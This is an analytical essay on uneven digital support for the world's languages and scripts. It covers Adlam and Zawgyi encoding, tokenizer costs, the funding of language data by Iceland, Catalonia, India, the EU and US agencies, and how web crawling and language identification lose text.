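*How a new alphabet is helping an ancient people write its own future* (Bach, 2019) describes how Abdoulaye and Ibrahima Barry began designing an alphabet for Fulani in Guinea in 1989, when they were 10 and 14. Fulani speakers wrote in Arabic or sometimes Latin letters, and improvised when a sound had no letter. The brothers' alphabet, now called Adlam, had 28 letters and ran from right to left. They taught it at markets, asked each student to teach three more people, and copied books by hand.

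The brothers asked about getting Adlam into Unicode but received no answer. They saved for almost a year to pay a company in Seattle for a font and keyboard. The font assigned Adlam's letter shapes to the code points of Arabic letters, so anyone without it saw a jumble of Arabic, and a web crawler would have stored the text that way too.

Ibrahima took a calligraphy class to improve the font. The class led to a conference, where new contacts introduced him to Michael Everson, an editor of the Unicode standard. Everson (2014) made the formal case in *Proposal for encoding the Adlam script in the SMP of the UCS*. The committee approved Adlam that year, and Unicode published its code points in June 2016.

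Google had produced an Adlam font and Android keyboard by 2018, according to Endangered Alphabets, a project on minority scripts. At Microsoft, Andrew Glass, who helped encode the Kharoṣṭhī script, designed Adlam keyboards, at first for an employee hackathon. Windows added Adlam in May 2019, thirty years after the brothers began creating the script and five years after the committee approved it. According to a Unicode document on Adlam's letterforms, by 2024 the script worked on all computing platforms and trained teachers were giving lessons in it across West Africa.

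More than 40 million people speak Fulani, but far fewer use Adlam. The brothers told Bach that they did not know how many people had learned it, perhaps hundreds of thousands or more. 500,000 users would be little more than 1% of speakers. Some writers confuse the two groups. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026), for example, says that an estimated 40 million people use Adlam.

Most Fulani speakers who write the language probably use Latin or Arabic letters, so better support for the Adlam script would not help them directly. Fulani has little training data in any script, with only 3.1 megabytes in CC-100, compared with 779 for Icelandic.

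### Burmese and the Zawgyi font

Unicode has included the Burmese script since 1999, but for years most people in Myanmar typed with Zawgyi, a font that uses many of the same code points for different shapes. Text typed for Zawgyi looks garbled in a Unicode font, and vice versa.

The Unicode Consortium's *Myanmar Encoding in Unicode* explains how Unicode differs from fonts such as Zawgyi. One Burmese sign wraps around the consonant it belongs to. Unicode gives this sign a single code point, and the font draws it at the right width. Fonts such as Zawgyi use up to eight code points for different versions and pieces of the sign, and the typist has to choose among them. Zawgyi also lets people type a vowel before or after its consonant, and the result looks the same. Two words that look identical can therefore be stored as different sequences of code points, so a search for one will miss the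 other.

A crawler can download a Zawgyi page, but nothing in the code points reliably identifies it as Zawgyi. Software has to guess from which sequences are more common in Zawgyi and which in Unicode. Carr, Hoffman and Swartz of Google say that no perfect signal exists, and some short strings are valid in both. Detectors with hand-written rules can also mistake correct Unicode text in Shan or Mon, two minority languages of Myanmar, for Zawgyi, and converting that text would corrupt it. Zawgyi supports only Burmese, so its popularity also made it harder for speakers of Shan and Mon to write online.

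CC-100 lists 178 megabytes of Burmese in Zawgyi and 46 in Unicode. Discarding the Zawgyi text would have removed about four fifths of the Burmese data, and keeping it unconverted would have mixed two incompatible encodings of the same words.

Converting Zawgyi text makes it usable. In *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2019) gathered about 28 million distinct lines of Burmese, mostly from Common Crawl, and used an open-source Google tool to find and convert the lines in Zawgyi. They trained translation systems on this text, a large amount of English news and the competition's parallel text. The added Burmese and English text together raised the score for translation into Burmese from 36.9 to 40.6 BLEU, so the gain does not measure the value of conversion alone.

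Myanmar's government moved its ministries to Unicode in April 2019 and set 1 October for the start of a national switch from Zawgyi, according to Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate from Zawgyi* (2019). Facebook added automatic conversion so that people using either system could read each other's posts, according to its *Integrating autoconversion* (2019).

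Myanmar's switch from Zawgyi to Unicode did not convert text that people had already published. *MADLAD-400* (2023), which describes a large multilingual web corpus, found that much of the corpus's text in Burmese script was still in Zawgyi. It reports converting every document with more than a 50% probability of being Zawgyi. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) warns that raw datasets may still contain Zawgyi text.

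Burmese is an extreme case, but other languages have similar fonts. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), a Google study of web text in hundreds of languages, cites Kruti Dev, a font for the Devanagari script of Hindi and Marathi. The font assigns Devanagari shapes to the codes of Latin letters and punctuation, so a Hindi sentence typed in Kruti Dev looks like random typing without the font.

### Reading printed pages

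A scanned book is only an image until optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the shapes of its characters into code points. OCR can also recover text in non-standard fonts, because it uses the shapes on the page rather than the underlying codes. *Language ID in the Wild* suggests using OCR for this purpose and notes that some languages may have text only in PDF files.

Optical character recognition (OCR) software supported only 34 of the 300 scripts in Fukui's database, leaving 88.7% without it. Fukui tested recognition on clean, computer-generated images in large type, and faded newsprint would be much harder to recognize. For a script with no OCR, an archive has to pay for scanning and then either find people to type out the pages or fund the development of the software.

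### Fukui's index

Fukui combined seven measures of digital support into one index:

- how efficiently tokenizers handle the script
- whether Unicode includes it
- how much web text exists in it
- how accurately AI models answer questions about it
- whether OCR software can read it
- whether machine translation systems support it
- whether phones and computers have a built-in keyboard for it

Only 29 of the 300 scripts (9.7%) had full support, which Fukui defines as having Unicode code points, entries in the tokenizers' vocabularies, OCR, machine translation, and built-in keyboards on all four major platforms.

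The 9.7% figure understates support for living languages because the database includes extinct scripts and systems such as Morse code, Japanese family crests and Chinese knot-records. It classes 158 scripts as living, and as many as 18% of those could have full support.

Fukui also says that 60 living scripts lack full support, but only 29 scripts are fully supported, so the number must be at least 129. The 60 consist of 44 scripts that Unicode has not encoded, 9 that tokenizer vocabularies leave out, and 7 that Unicode does not class as letters. The count of 60 does not cover missing keyboards, OCR or translation.

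### What extra tokens cost

A tokenizer's vocabulary consists of sequences that were common in the text used to build it, so a frequent English word is usually a single token. When a character is missing from the vocabulary, the tokenizer splits it into bytes, the small units in which computers store data. An Adlam letter takes up four bytes, so it can become four tokens.

Fukui measured tokens per written character, counting a letter and its attached marks as one character. The texts were translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Bible in 45 scripts, and the tokenizers came from GPT-4o, Mistral v3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4. The models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the newest ones.

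| Script | Tokens per character (English = 1) |
|---|---|
| Limbu (eastern Himalaya) | 31.7 |
| Adlam | 20.9 |
| Cherokee | 13.6 |
| Canadian Aboriginal syllabics | 13.1 |
| Median of the 45 scripts | 8.6 |

The figure for Adlam is about what one would expect. If an English token covers four or five letters and each Adlam letter takes four tokens, Adlam needs 16 to 20 times as many tokens for the same number of letters. Attached marks could account for the rest of the difference.

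Suppose a company charges $2 per million tokens, a page of English takes 500 tokens, and the same page in Adlam has equally many letters:

| | English | Adlam |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per page | 500 | 10,450 |
| Price of 1,000 pages | $1.00 | $20.90 |
| Pages that fit in a 200,000-token context window | 400 | 19 |

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. This model's window could hold a long book in English but only a short report in Adlam.

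Fukui's claim that a query in Limbu costs 31.7 times as much as one in English would be true only if both needed the same number of characters. A Cherokee character stands for a whole syllable, and a Limbu consonant with its vowel sign counts as one character, so sentences in these scripts need fewer characters than English ones. The extra cost per sentence is probably still large, but well below the figures in the table. Adlam is an alphabet like the Latin one, so its figure should be closer to the true cost.

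Part of the problem would be easy to fix. Giving every Adlam letter its own token would take fewer than a hundred vocabulary entries, and many vocabularies have over 100,000. Adlam text would then take about five times as many tokens as English, down from about 20 times. The model would still need Adlam text to learn what the letters mean, and Fukui found no usable Wikipedia paragraphs in the script.

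### Did empires cause the gap?

Fukui argues that the differences between scripts originated in imperial conquest. In this account, conquest reduced the number of people using a script, the smaller population produced less web text, and tokenizers built on that text handled the script badly.

Fukui tested the chain on the 45 scripts by estimating each link separately. Scripts with more imperial intervention tended to have fewer speakers (−0.68), those with more speakers tended to have more web text (1.08), and those with more web text tended to need fewer tokens per character (−0.40). Multiplying the three coefficients gives an indirect effect of about 0.29, meaning that more intervention was associated with more tokens per character through this chain. The remaining direct effect was indistinguishable from zero.

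To estimate the uncertainty in the 0.29 figure, Fukui drew 10,000 random samples of 45 from the same scripts, allowing repeats, and recalculated the effect each time. The simplest 95% confidence interval runs from 0.006 to 0.756. Fukui's main criterion is a more conservative interval that corrects for skew and runs from −0.044 to 0.667. Because this interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no indirect effect, and Fukui therefore calls the evidence "suggestive rather than confirmatory".

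The estimate also depends heavily on individual scripts. It was 0.477 before Fukui added the last few scripts to the sample, and removing Coptic alone would lower it to 0.197. Fukui points out that comparable text could be found for only 45 scripts, which explains the small sample but does not make the estimate more precise.

The link from web text to tokenizers is the most convincing, since developers build vocabularies from common sequences. This link changed little when Fukui controlled for national income. The link from empire to population is weaker because communities that were already small may have been easier to conquer. The population figures are also doubtful if Fukui counted all speakers of a language as users of its script, as the paper does for Adlam.

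Adlam does not fit the proposed chain. The brothers invented it three decades after Guinea's independence, for a language with tens of millions of speakers. Colonial schooling may still have reduced the amount of written Fulani. Abdoulaye Barry told Bach that Fulani people in Guinea used to produce many books and manuscripts in Arabic letters, but largely stopped after France made French the language of teaching. Fukui's model cannot account for this effect, because written Fulani could decline even if the number of speakers did not fall.

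## Who has paid for language data and tools

Anyone can crawl the web, but recordings with transcripts, annotated text, translations and tests cost money. Companies pay for them in languages with large or rich markets. In most other languages, the money has come from governments, research programmes and security agencies, and since 2025 increasingly from private foundations. These funders have different goals, so they have supported different languages and kinds of data.

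### Iceland

Few people speak Icelandic, so software seldom supports it. In 2012 a European survey rated support for the language as weak or non-existent in all four areas it examined. The findings reached the Icelandic media and parliament. Parliament voted unanimously for a long-term plan in 2014, and in 2017 the government agreed to fund a five-year programme. According to *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2019–2023* (Nikulásdóttir, Guðnason and colleagues, 2020), a non-profit foundation called Almannarómur managed the programme and gave the work to a consortium of nine universities, institutes, companies and associations. The consortium built text collections, speech recognition, speech synthesis, machine translation and a spelling and grammar checker, and published everything under open licences.

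Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs paid ISK 1,713 million directly for Icelandic language technology between 2018 and 2022, according to its *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024). A competitive research fund added about ISK 542 million. The total is roughly €16 million at 140 krónur to the euro, or about €43 for each of 370,000 speakers.

The main text collection, the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, already had 1.3 billion words when the programme started, and the consortium planned to release a larger version every year. A public appeal, with Iceland's president as patron, brought in thousands of hours of voice recordings. Books were harder to get because authors feared piracy and models that could imitate their style. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs' *The Icelandic Approach* (2024) describes a compromise with the Writers' Union of Iceland.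 The programme would cut manuscripts into pieces of about 500 words, add them to the corpus in random order, and normally leave out the authors' names.

In May 2022 Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to American technology companies to show them the data. OpenAI agreed to work with Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company. Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers, who gave GPT-4 prompts in Icelandic, chose the best of four answers and edited it into an ideal one. OpenAI then trained the model further on the results. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes this process. Iceland later gave OpenAI more than 4 billion words of text, which the company has used since GPT-4 Turbo. Microsoft also used the programme's open data in its Icelandic speech recogniser.

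It is hard to say how much this work improved AI models' Icelandic. Before GPT-4, Miðeind's team had trained a GPT-3 model on 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. OpenAI reports that the feedback method it used for GPT-4 gets results from just 100 examples. A hundred examples cannot teach a model a language, so GPT-4 must have learned most of its Icelandic from its general training data. In 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, ranked highest on Miðeind's Icelandic leaderboard. The programme may still have helped, since open licences allow every company to train on the same text.

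Poor tests made the programme's effect even harder to measure. The ministry acknowledged in its 2024 plan that nobody had yet published solid test data for the programme's tools. *The Icelandic Approach* suggested using machine translation to produce some tests of AI models, but *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found that machine-translated and synthetic Icelandic tests were clearly worse than tests written or translated by people.

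In *Beyond IceBERT*, Einarsson (2026) collected 9 billion tokens of openly available Icelandic text after removing duplicates, compared with 2.7 billion for IceBERT, the standard Icelandic model of 2022. Much of this text comes from international web crawls that would exist without any Icelandic programme. But the crawls overlap heavily, and 84% of the Icelandic documents in FineWeb2 have a near-copy in another source. Most of the text found in only one source comes from the open part of the Gigaword Corpus and a collection of PDFs, so public money paid for text that the crawlers had largely missed.

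The programme had much less success in getting Icelandic companies to use its tools. The original plan included a fund to help them, but the government never set it up. The competitive research fund was also supposed to involve businesses, but nearly all its projects went wholly or partly to researchers building more infrastructure. Almannarómur had only one employee working on the programme, and it was unclear who was responsible for promoting the results. *The Icelandic Approach*, which the ministry published six months later as a possible model for other countries, mentions a fund that reimbursed companies for half their costs but not how few took part.

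The ministry's plan for 2024 to 2026 proposed at least ISK 285 million a year, including ISK 60 million for companies that adopt the tools. That is less than the average of ISK 343 million a year it had previously paid directly. A new national AI centre has a budget of about ISK 1.4 billion, half of it from the EU, according to the University of Iceland. Only part of that money is for language, because the centre also covers fields such as health care and energy.

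AI companies have meanwhile started offering their products to Icelandic schools. A pilot gives teachers access to Claude for preparing lessons (Min, *Anthropic to bring its AI to hundreds of teachers in Iceland*, 2025), and the Directorate of Education and School Services' *AI Pilot Project* lists Google as a second partner. In October 2026 a government-appointed group made 69 more proposals on AI, some about language technology and data (Iceland Review, *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government*, 2026).

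### Catalonia

Catalan has nearly 30 times as many speakers as Icelandic, but its only nation state is tiny Andorra. The regional government of Catalonia started AINA with the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in 2020 to produce Catalan corpora and models that companies can build into voice assistants, translators and chatbots. The project's first budget, for 2020 to 2024, was €13.5 million. The government later promised another €12 million, at €3 million a year until 2026. In the center's *El BSC rebrà 12 milions de la Generalitat*, associate director Josep Martorell says that once AINA is complete, no company will have an excuse for leaving Catalan out of its services.

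The Catalan government has also tried to solve the adoption problem that Iceland had. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Aina Challenge kicks off* (2025) announced €1 million for up to 22 projects that use AI in Catalan, or about €45,000 each if all 22 are funded. AINA is small compared with the government's whole language policy budget, which is €126 million for 2026, according to Diari Catalunya's *Record budget for Catalan*.

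AINA cannot be the main reason Catalan has so much text online. MADLAD-400 contains 10 billion tokens of Catalan from web crawls that end in 2022, and much of that text is older than AINA. Volunteers had been publishing in Catalan for decades. Softcatalà, a non-profit association, began translating software into Catalan in the 1990s, and the Catalan Wikipedia opened in March 2001, two months after the English one. Diari de la Llengua's *Intel·ligència artificial en català amb caliu humà* (2026) reports that Softcatalà has since opened two websites where speakers can help improve the written and spoken Catalan of AI models.

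### Spending per speaker

The table compares several public programmes. The figures for Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania come from Kayser-Bril's *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (2026), and the Dutch figure comes from Nikulásdóttir and colleagues. The row for India covers Bhashini, a translation programme with an initial budget of about 5 billion rupees over three years. The Catalan row is based on the assumption that AINA's two budgets do not overlap.

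| Funder | Spending per year (€ million) | Speakers (millions) | Euros per speaker per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, 2018–2022 | 3.2 | 0.37 | 8.70 |
| Lithuania, recent | almost 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Estonia, recent | almost 1 | 1.1 | 0.90 |
| Catalonia, 2020–2026 | 3.6 | 10 | 0.36 |
| Netherlands and Flanders, 2004–2011 | 1.3 | 24 | 0.05 |
| India, from 2022 | 20 | 1,200 | 0.02 |
| Slovakia, since 2002 | 0.03 | 5 | 0.006 |

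The rows are only roughly comparable. The Slovak funding pays for one national corpus, for example, while Iceland's also paid for speech technology and translation software.

Iceland and Catalonia spend about the same amount per year, although Catalan has 27 times as many speakers as Icelandic. A speech recogniser needs about as many hours of recordings for a small language as for a large one, so the cost per speaker rises as the number of speakers falls. India spends only two cents per speaker, but its €20 million a year, divided among the 22 languages that Bhashini covers, is about €0.9 million per language, close to what Estonia spends on Estonian.

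For very small languages, the fixed cost is a serious obstacle. The Faroe Islands have a proposal for 14 AI measures from 2027 to 2030, centred on Faroese, but no funding for them yet (All Things Nordic's *Faroe Islands Put Their Language at the Heart* (2026)). Faroese has some 70,000 speakers, so a programme as large as Iceland's would cost about €45 per speaker per year.

Governments also fund language technology for reasons that have little to do with speakers' needs. In 2022 Spain allocated €1 billion over five years to promoting its languages in the digital economy. Kayser-Bril argues that Spain wants to dominate AI services in Latin America, and may be supporting Catalan, Basque and Galician partly to outdo regional governments that want independence. However, Science|Business' *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* describes a national project for Spanish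 and the co-official languages that the Catalan government supports.

### India and the Eighth Schedule

The Eighth Schedule of India's constitution lists 22 languages, and Indian governments have largely used this list to decide which languages get technology. Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched Bhashini in July 2022 to provide translation and speech services in all 22, mainly so that people can use public services in their own language. It pays universities and institutes to collect data and build models, which it offers to government departments and companies.

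AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, produced much of the data with money from Bhashini and private philanthropists. In 2023 it released a collection of about 230 million sentence pairs between English and the 22 languages. Software found most of them on the web, but translators wrote about 644,000 by hand. These matter most for languages such as Bodo and Santali, which have very little parallel text online. The group's IndicVoices collection (2024) added 7,348 hours of speech from more than 16,000 people in all 22 languages.

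Whether a language is on the list depends little on how many speakers it has. In the 2011 census, 24,821 people gave Sanskrit, a listed language, as their mother tongue, while Bhili had 10.4 million speakers and is not listed. The scheduled languages covered 96.7% of the population, leaving out about 40 million people. That figure understates the gap, because the census counted more than 50 million speakers of Bhojpuri and 16 million of Chhattisgarhi under Hindi.

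The government has no fixed criteria for adding a language to the list, and the languages added most recently, in 2003, had the backing of political movements. Bodo was added as part of a peace settlement. When a community's campaign succeeds, its language is included in every later data project that follows the list.

Languages outside India's list of scheduled languages depend on separate initiatives. In September 2025 the Ministry of Tribal Affairs launched a test version of Adi Vaani, a translation app for Bhili, Gondi, Mundari and Santali. Of these, only Santali is scheduled. Google pays for Vaani, an unrelated project of the Indian Institute of Science, which selects speakers by district and records whatever language they use. It will therefore find Bhili and Bhojpuri speakers without anyone first having to decide whether to fund those languages.

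### South Africa

South Africa's constitution requires the state to treat the official languages equitably, and the country's data programmes have tried to produce about the same amount of data for each. In the early 2010s the Department of Arts and Culture paid for recordings of around 200 speakers in each of the 11 official languages, which gave more than 50 hours of transcribed speech per language. A parallel project aimed for at least a million words of text in each language except English. isiZulu has more than ten times as many speakers as isiNdebele, which has about a million, but the two languages received roughly the same amount of data.

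Since 2016 South Africa's Department of Science and Innovation has funded a permanent centre, the South African Centre for Digital Language Resources (SADiLaR), at North-West University. SADiLaR stores and distributes language data, digitises more text and trains researchers. Data from short projects often disappears or becomes unusable after the money runs out, and a permanent centre avoids this problem.

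Equal treatment helps the smaller languages most, but the amounts of text are still tiny by current standards. A million words is less than a thousandth of the Icelandic text in FineWeb2. Much of the South African text came from government websites, so it has the same narrow vocabulary as other official documents. The annotated text and recordings are probably more valuable than the plain text, because a web crawl cannot supply them.

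### European research money

The European Parliament passed a resolution in 2018 calling for languages to have equal support in digital technology. The European Language Equality project followed with EU funding. It ran from 2021 to 2023 and had 52 partners in its first phase. Its main product was a way to measure how far each European language is from that goal.

The measure has two parts. The technological part gives each corpus, tool and model in a catalogue points for features such as its type and how freely people can use it, then adds up the points for each language. The contextual part covers conditions that make it easier or harder to develop technology, such as the number of speakers, the economy, legal status, education and online media. The researchers considered 72 factors, found usable data for 46, put those on a common scale and averaged them.

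Publishing separate scores for conditions and tools helps a funder more than combining them into one. If a language has good conditions but few tools, paying for tools is probably enough. If both scores are low, a new speech recogniser may have nobody to maintain it and few services to run on.

The technological score has a serious weakness, because it counts what people have entered in a catalogue. A language whose researchers register every small dataset can overtake one whose researchers don't, and the points are a poor guide to whether a tool works well. The broad result is still believable. The project rated support for English as good, for German, French and Spanish as moderate, and for nearly all the others as fragmentary or weak. It recommended a large, long-term EU programme to close the gap by 2030, but its own budget went mostly to surveys and planning.

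From 2022 to 2025, Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, supported the consortium behind the HPLT 3.0 dataset. Universities, a Spanish company and the Common Crawl Foundation shared the work. They processed about 7.2 petabytes of archived web pages into 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 language-script combinations. The non-English part has 13 trillion tokens, compared with 4.9 trillion in FineWeb2.

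The gain differs a lot between languages:

| Language | HPLT 3.0 (billion tokens) | FineWeb2 (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 22 | 12 |
| Basque | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Galician | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Finnish | 73 | 48 |
| Norwegian | 52 | 53 |

The Basque dataset more than doubled in size because the consortium searched more web crawls, including 3.3 petabytes from the Internet Archive. But this approach can only recover text that people have already published. In up to 25 of the datasets, especially those for African languages, more than half of the documents still come from biblical sites.

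*HPLT 3.0* also includes 127 tests for language models, but only in nine European languages, which the consortium chose partly because it had native speakers on the team. The project provides Yoruba text, for example, but no test of whether a model has learned Yoruba from it.

### Babel and LORELEI

US security agencies have paid for data in many languages that other funders ignored. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran the Babel programme from 2012 to about 2016. The programme aimed to develop software that could search telephone conversations for particular words in any language, even with little transcribed speech to train it on.

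Babel collected data in 25 languages, including Igbo, Javanese, Amharic, Zulu, Kurmanji, Guarani and Tok Pisin. IARPA wanted a mix of sound systems, grammars and regions so that research teams could not tune their methods to one type of language. Each year the teams had to build a system for a surprise language within weeks, or within days in later years. For most of the languages, a contractor recorded around 200 hours of telephone speech and transcribed part of it, compared with the nine hours of Yoruba recordings in Common Voice.

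In 2015, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, started LORELEI, a program to help the United States respond to disasters and other emergencies in places where few Americans speak the language. Microsoft had shown that this was possible after the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, when its engineers took less than five days to release a Haitian Creole translator. They built it partly with data that Carnegie Mellon University had collected for a military project in the 1990s.

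LORELEI used two groups of languages. More than 20 "representative" languages, including Yoruba, Hausa, Somali, Tamil and Wolof, covered a wide range of language families so that teams could transfer what they learned to a related language. The "incident" languages, which included Uyghur, Tigrinya, Oromo, Kinyarwanda, Sinhala, Odia and Ilocano, remained secret until each test began. In the Uyghur test, teams had to use local text to find out what had happened in an earthquake and where people needed help.

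The official selection criteria were mostly linguistic, but a security agency only pays for languages that could matter to its mission. The resulting list was very different from one a company would choose. Few customers would pay for tools in Tigrinya or Uyghur, but wars and disasters can suddenly make these languages important to a government.

The research teams got the data first. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes it to everyone else, released the Babel recordings of Igbo in 2019, about four years after the contractor made them, and the first LORELEI collections in 2020. Universities can license the data for research, but companies generally have to pay a substantial annual fee to join the consortium before they can use its data in products. A start-up in Lagos may therefore find it harder to use the Igbo recordings than a large American company would.

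Speakers may also object to what language tools are used for. Kayser-Bril reports that some Roma people fear a language model fluent in Romani could help police eavesdrop on them. No government paid for that model, but the worry applies even more strongly to a programme whose stated aim was to search phone calls.

### Companies

A company adds a language if it expects the extra revenue to exceed the cost. Suppose good support for a language costs €1 million a year in data, annotators and testing, and each subscriber brings in €100 a year after other expenses. To break even, the company needs 10,000 subscribers who would not have signed up without that support.

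Better Icelandic or Amharic would not bring in enough new subscriptions to cover the investment. In Iceland, 10,000 subscribers would be almost 3% of all speakers. Many Icelanders could afford the subscription, but most speak English well and may subscribe anyway, so better Icelandic brings in little extra money. In Ethiopia, 10,000 people are only 0.03% of Amharic speakers, and many Amharic speakers cannot use the product in English, but €100 is around a tenth of the average annual income.

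Cheap data can persuade a company to add a language. The Icelandic ministry found that most foreign companies were willing to add Icelandic if it took little effort or money. Iceland covered much of the expense by providing free text, tests and volunteers.

Burkert and colleagues list ten languages that they believe get dedicated training and testing from every major AI lab: English, German, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Polish, Korean and Arabic. The list includes Korean but omits Indonesian, which has more than twice as many speakers and a larger share of Common Crawl. South Korea's much higher income is an obvious explanation. But the list is the researchers' judgment, and AI companies rarely publish how much they spend on each language.

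Companies have recently referred openly to markets in their announcements. When OpenAI introduced IndQA, a test of Indian languages and culture, in November 2025, it said India was ChatGPT's second-largest market. Anthropic also called India its second-largest market when it opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026, and described work to collect better training data in ten of the country's most widely spoken languages. Bhashini covers 22 languages because the constitution lists them. Neither list includes Bhili, and the 12 languages that are only on Bhashini's list depend much more on public money.

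Teigland (2026) makes a similar point about much richer countries in *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller*, written for the Language Council of Norway. Teigland argues that the Nordic region is a small market for the technology giants, whose interests don't always match its own, and that it should develop its own language models. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, goes further in an article for CEPA, an American policy institute, where he thinks market forces are unlikely ever to direct enough money to low-resource languages. Schlaepfer suggests that governments could require better language support in what they buy.

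Companies sometimes add languages for other reasons. Microsoft launched a translator for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, in May 2013, before Igbo or Somali had any machine translation system. Occhini and colleagues cite this as an example of developers following their personal preferences, but marketing probably mattered at least as much, since a new *Star Trek* film opened in the United States that week and Microsoft had worked with the studio. Google added Igbo and Somali in December 2013, but Microsoft did not offer Igbo until 2022.

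The Klingon translator was a cheap publicity project, so it is weak evidence of how Microsoft spent most of its translation budget. Still, it shows that Microsoft's lack of an Igbo translator was not purely a technical problem. Klingon had far less text than Igbo, but it got a translator because enthusiasts had prepared dictionaries and examples and somebody at Microsoft wanted to do it.

Corporate research teams have also worked on many unprofitable languages. In November 2025 Meta released open speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no such system had covered before. Few of these languages will earn Meta much money, but the project attracts researchers and good publicity. Including a language in a research release is also much cheaper than supporting it in a product, which requires continual testing and fixes.

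### Does money explain the results?

Some well-funded programmes have produced little that AI developers can use. India began its Technology Development for Indian Languages programme in 1991 and spent three decades supporting fonts, corpora, translation systems and speech software at public institutes. When AI4Bharat needed text to train language models in 2020, it had to crawl the web, mostly news sites, where it found nearly 9 billion tokens in 11 Indian languages and Indian English. The programme's corpora were much smaller, and users often had to apply for access. The programme's fonts and keyboards may have had a larger effect than its corpora, because they helped people write the news articles that AI4Bharat later collected.

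How a programme spends its money also matters. Estonia's first national programme (2006–2010) cost €3.4 million, and an evaluation rated at least 84% of its projects as satisfactory. The second (2011–2017) distributed €5.5 million through open competitions. Nikulásdóttir and colleagues explain that this left gaps, because nobody made sure the winning projects covered everything Estonian needed, and researchers often preferred prototypes to stable software. Iceland's planners knew about this problem and assigned their core projects directly to the consortium. Their competitive fund also went mostly to researchers.

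Slovakia spends only about €30,000 a year on its national corpus, but Slovak has several times as much web text as Icelandic. Slovak has more than ten times as many speakers, and they use it at school, at work and in the press. A state that runs its schools and offices in a language pays for most of the text in that language through those budgets, so counting only its spending on language technology understates public support.

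Volunteers can achieve a lot without a state programme. Kabyle, a Berber language of northern Algeria, has several million speakers, but Algeria did not make Berber an official language until 2016. Kabyle speakers have recorded more than 500 hours for Common Voice, over 50 times as much as Yoruba speakers, and have added hundreds of thousands of sentences to Tatoeba, an open collection of translated sentences. Many of them see using the language as a political cause, which may explain why so many took part. Few communities have as many committed volunteers, and short sentences read aloud are a poor substitute for books and news.

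Small languages also benefit from money that other people spend on larger ones. Einarsson trained some Icelandic models from scratch and others from existing English models of the same size. On four tasks, at each of the three largest sizes, the models that started from English were not significantly worse than models trained from scratch on four times as much Icelandic text. At two of those sizes, this was also true when the models trained from scratch had eight times as much text. Iceland could not collect that much more Icelandic text however much it spent, but English models are free to download.

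Icelandic text was still necessary. Without extra training in Icelandic, a model trained on more than 1,800 languages scored only 50.1 on a test of whether sentences are grammatical, compared with 73.6 for IceBERT. The best of Einarsson's models, which was trained first on English and then on the 9 billion Icelandic tokens, scored 80.9.

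## How existing text is lost in collection and filtering

A published text may never reach a training set. A blog in Buginese, which about four million people speak in Indonesia, will reach one only if a crawler finds it, software recognises the language, and quality filters keep the posts. Developers built most of these tools for languages with far more text.

### Finding the page

A crawler starts from a list of known addresses, called seeds, and follows the links it finds, so it can easily miss a blog that few other sites link to. Some site owners also ask crawlers to stay away, and Common Crawl respects those requests.

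Common Crawl also cuts off large files. Until March 2025, it stored only about the first million bytes of each file, and the limit is now about five million. Few ordinary web pages are that long, but scanned books and reports often are. A PDF normally keeps its index at the end, so software may be unable to read one that has been cut off.

Common Crawl (2024) asked speakers of languages other than English to send in website addresses to add to its crawl seeds. By September 2025, this Web Languages Project had received 266 contributions from 67 people and added more than 4,700 addresses, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). Common Crawl's small team speaks only a handful of languages, so 42 of the lists still needed a speaker to check them, including those for Japanese and Portuguese.

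One good seed address can lead to thousands of pages, so the number of addresses is a poor measure of how much text the project has found. Changes in each language's share of pages aren't a much better measure. Basque rose from 0.031% of pages in September 2025 to 0.049% in March 2026, but Icelandic fell slightly, and Polish, which has plenty of well-linked sites, rose by almost a quarter. Shares vary so much between crawls that it would be necessary to trace which pages came from the project's seeds before crediting it with the Basque increase.

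A deeper crawl can find more text. For *Language ID in the Wild*, Google researchers searched over 100 billion pages in 2020. In the smaller languages that the datasets shared, they collected about 20 times as much text as CCNet and 180 times as much as OSCAR, two corpora based on Common Crawl. Both corpora used only a small part of Common Crawl's archive, so Google's lead over FineWeb2, which draws on 96 crawls, would probably be much smaller.

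### Recognising the language

If a crawler finds a blog in Buginese, Common Crawl's language table won't count it as Buginese, because the language is not among the 160 that its detector, CLD2, can recognise. CLD2 compares the letter sequences on a page with patterns from those languages and reports the best matches, so it might label the blog as Indonesian or fail to identify it. The table would show no Buginese even if the web had a million pages in the language, and any mislabelled pages would inflate the counts for other languages.

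Google's researchers found that most of the text their detector labelled as Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. The detector's training data included those two languages only in Cyrillic script, so Uyghur was the closest label it had.

Newer detectors have many more labels. GlotLID, which Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb2, has almost 1,900. But extra labels help only if the detector applies them correctly, and until recently researchers mostly tested detectors on clean text such as professional translations, legal documents and Bible verses.

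Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) created CommonLID, a test made from real web pages. They took documents from two Common Crawl releases and from MADLAD-400, and used existing detectors to guess each document's language. Volunteers then chose a language they knew and highlighted the lines written in it. Most volunteers were language technology researchers, and anyone who annotated at least 100 documents could become a co-author. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) lists 97 co-authors.

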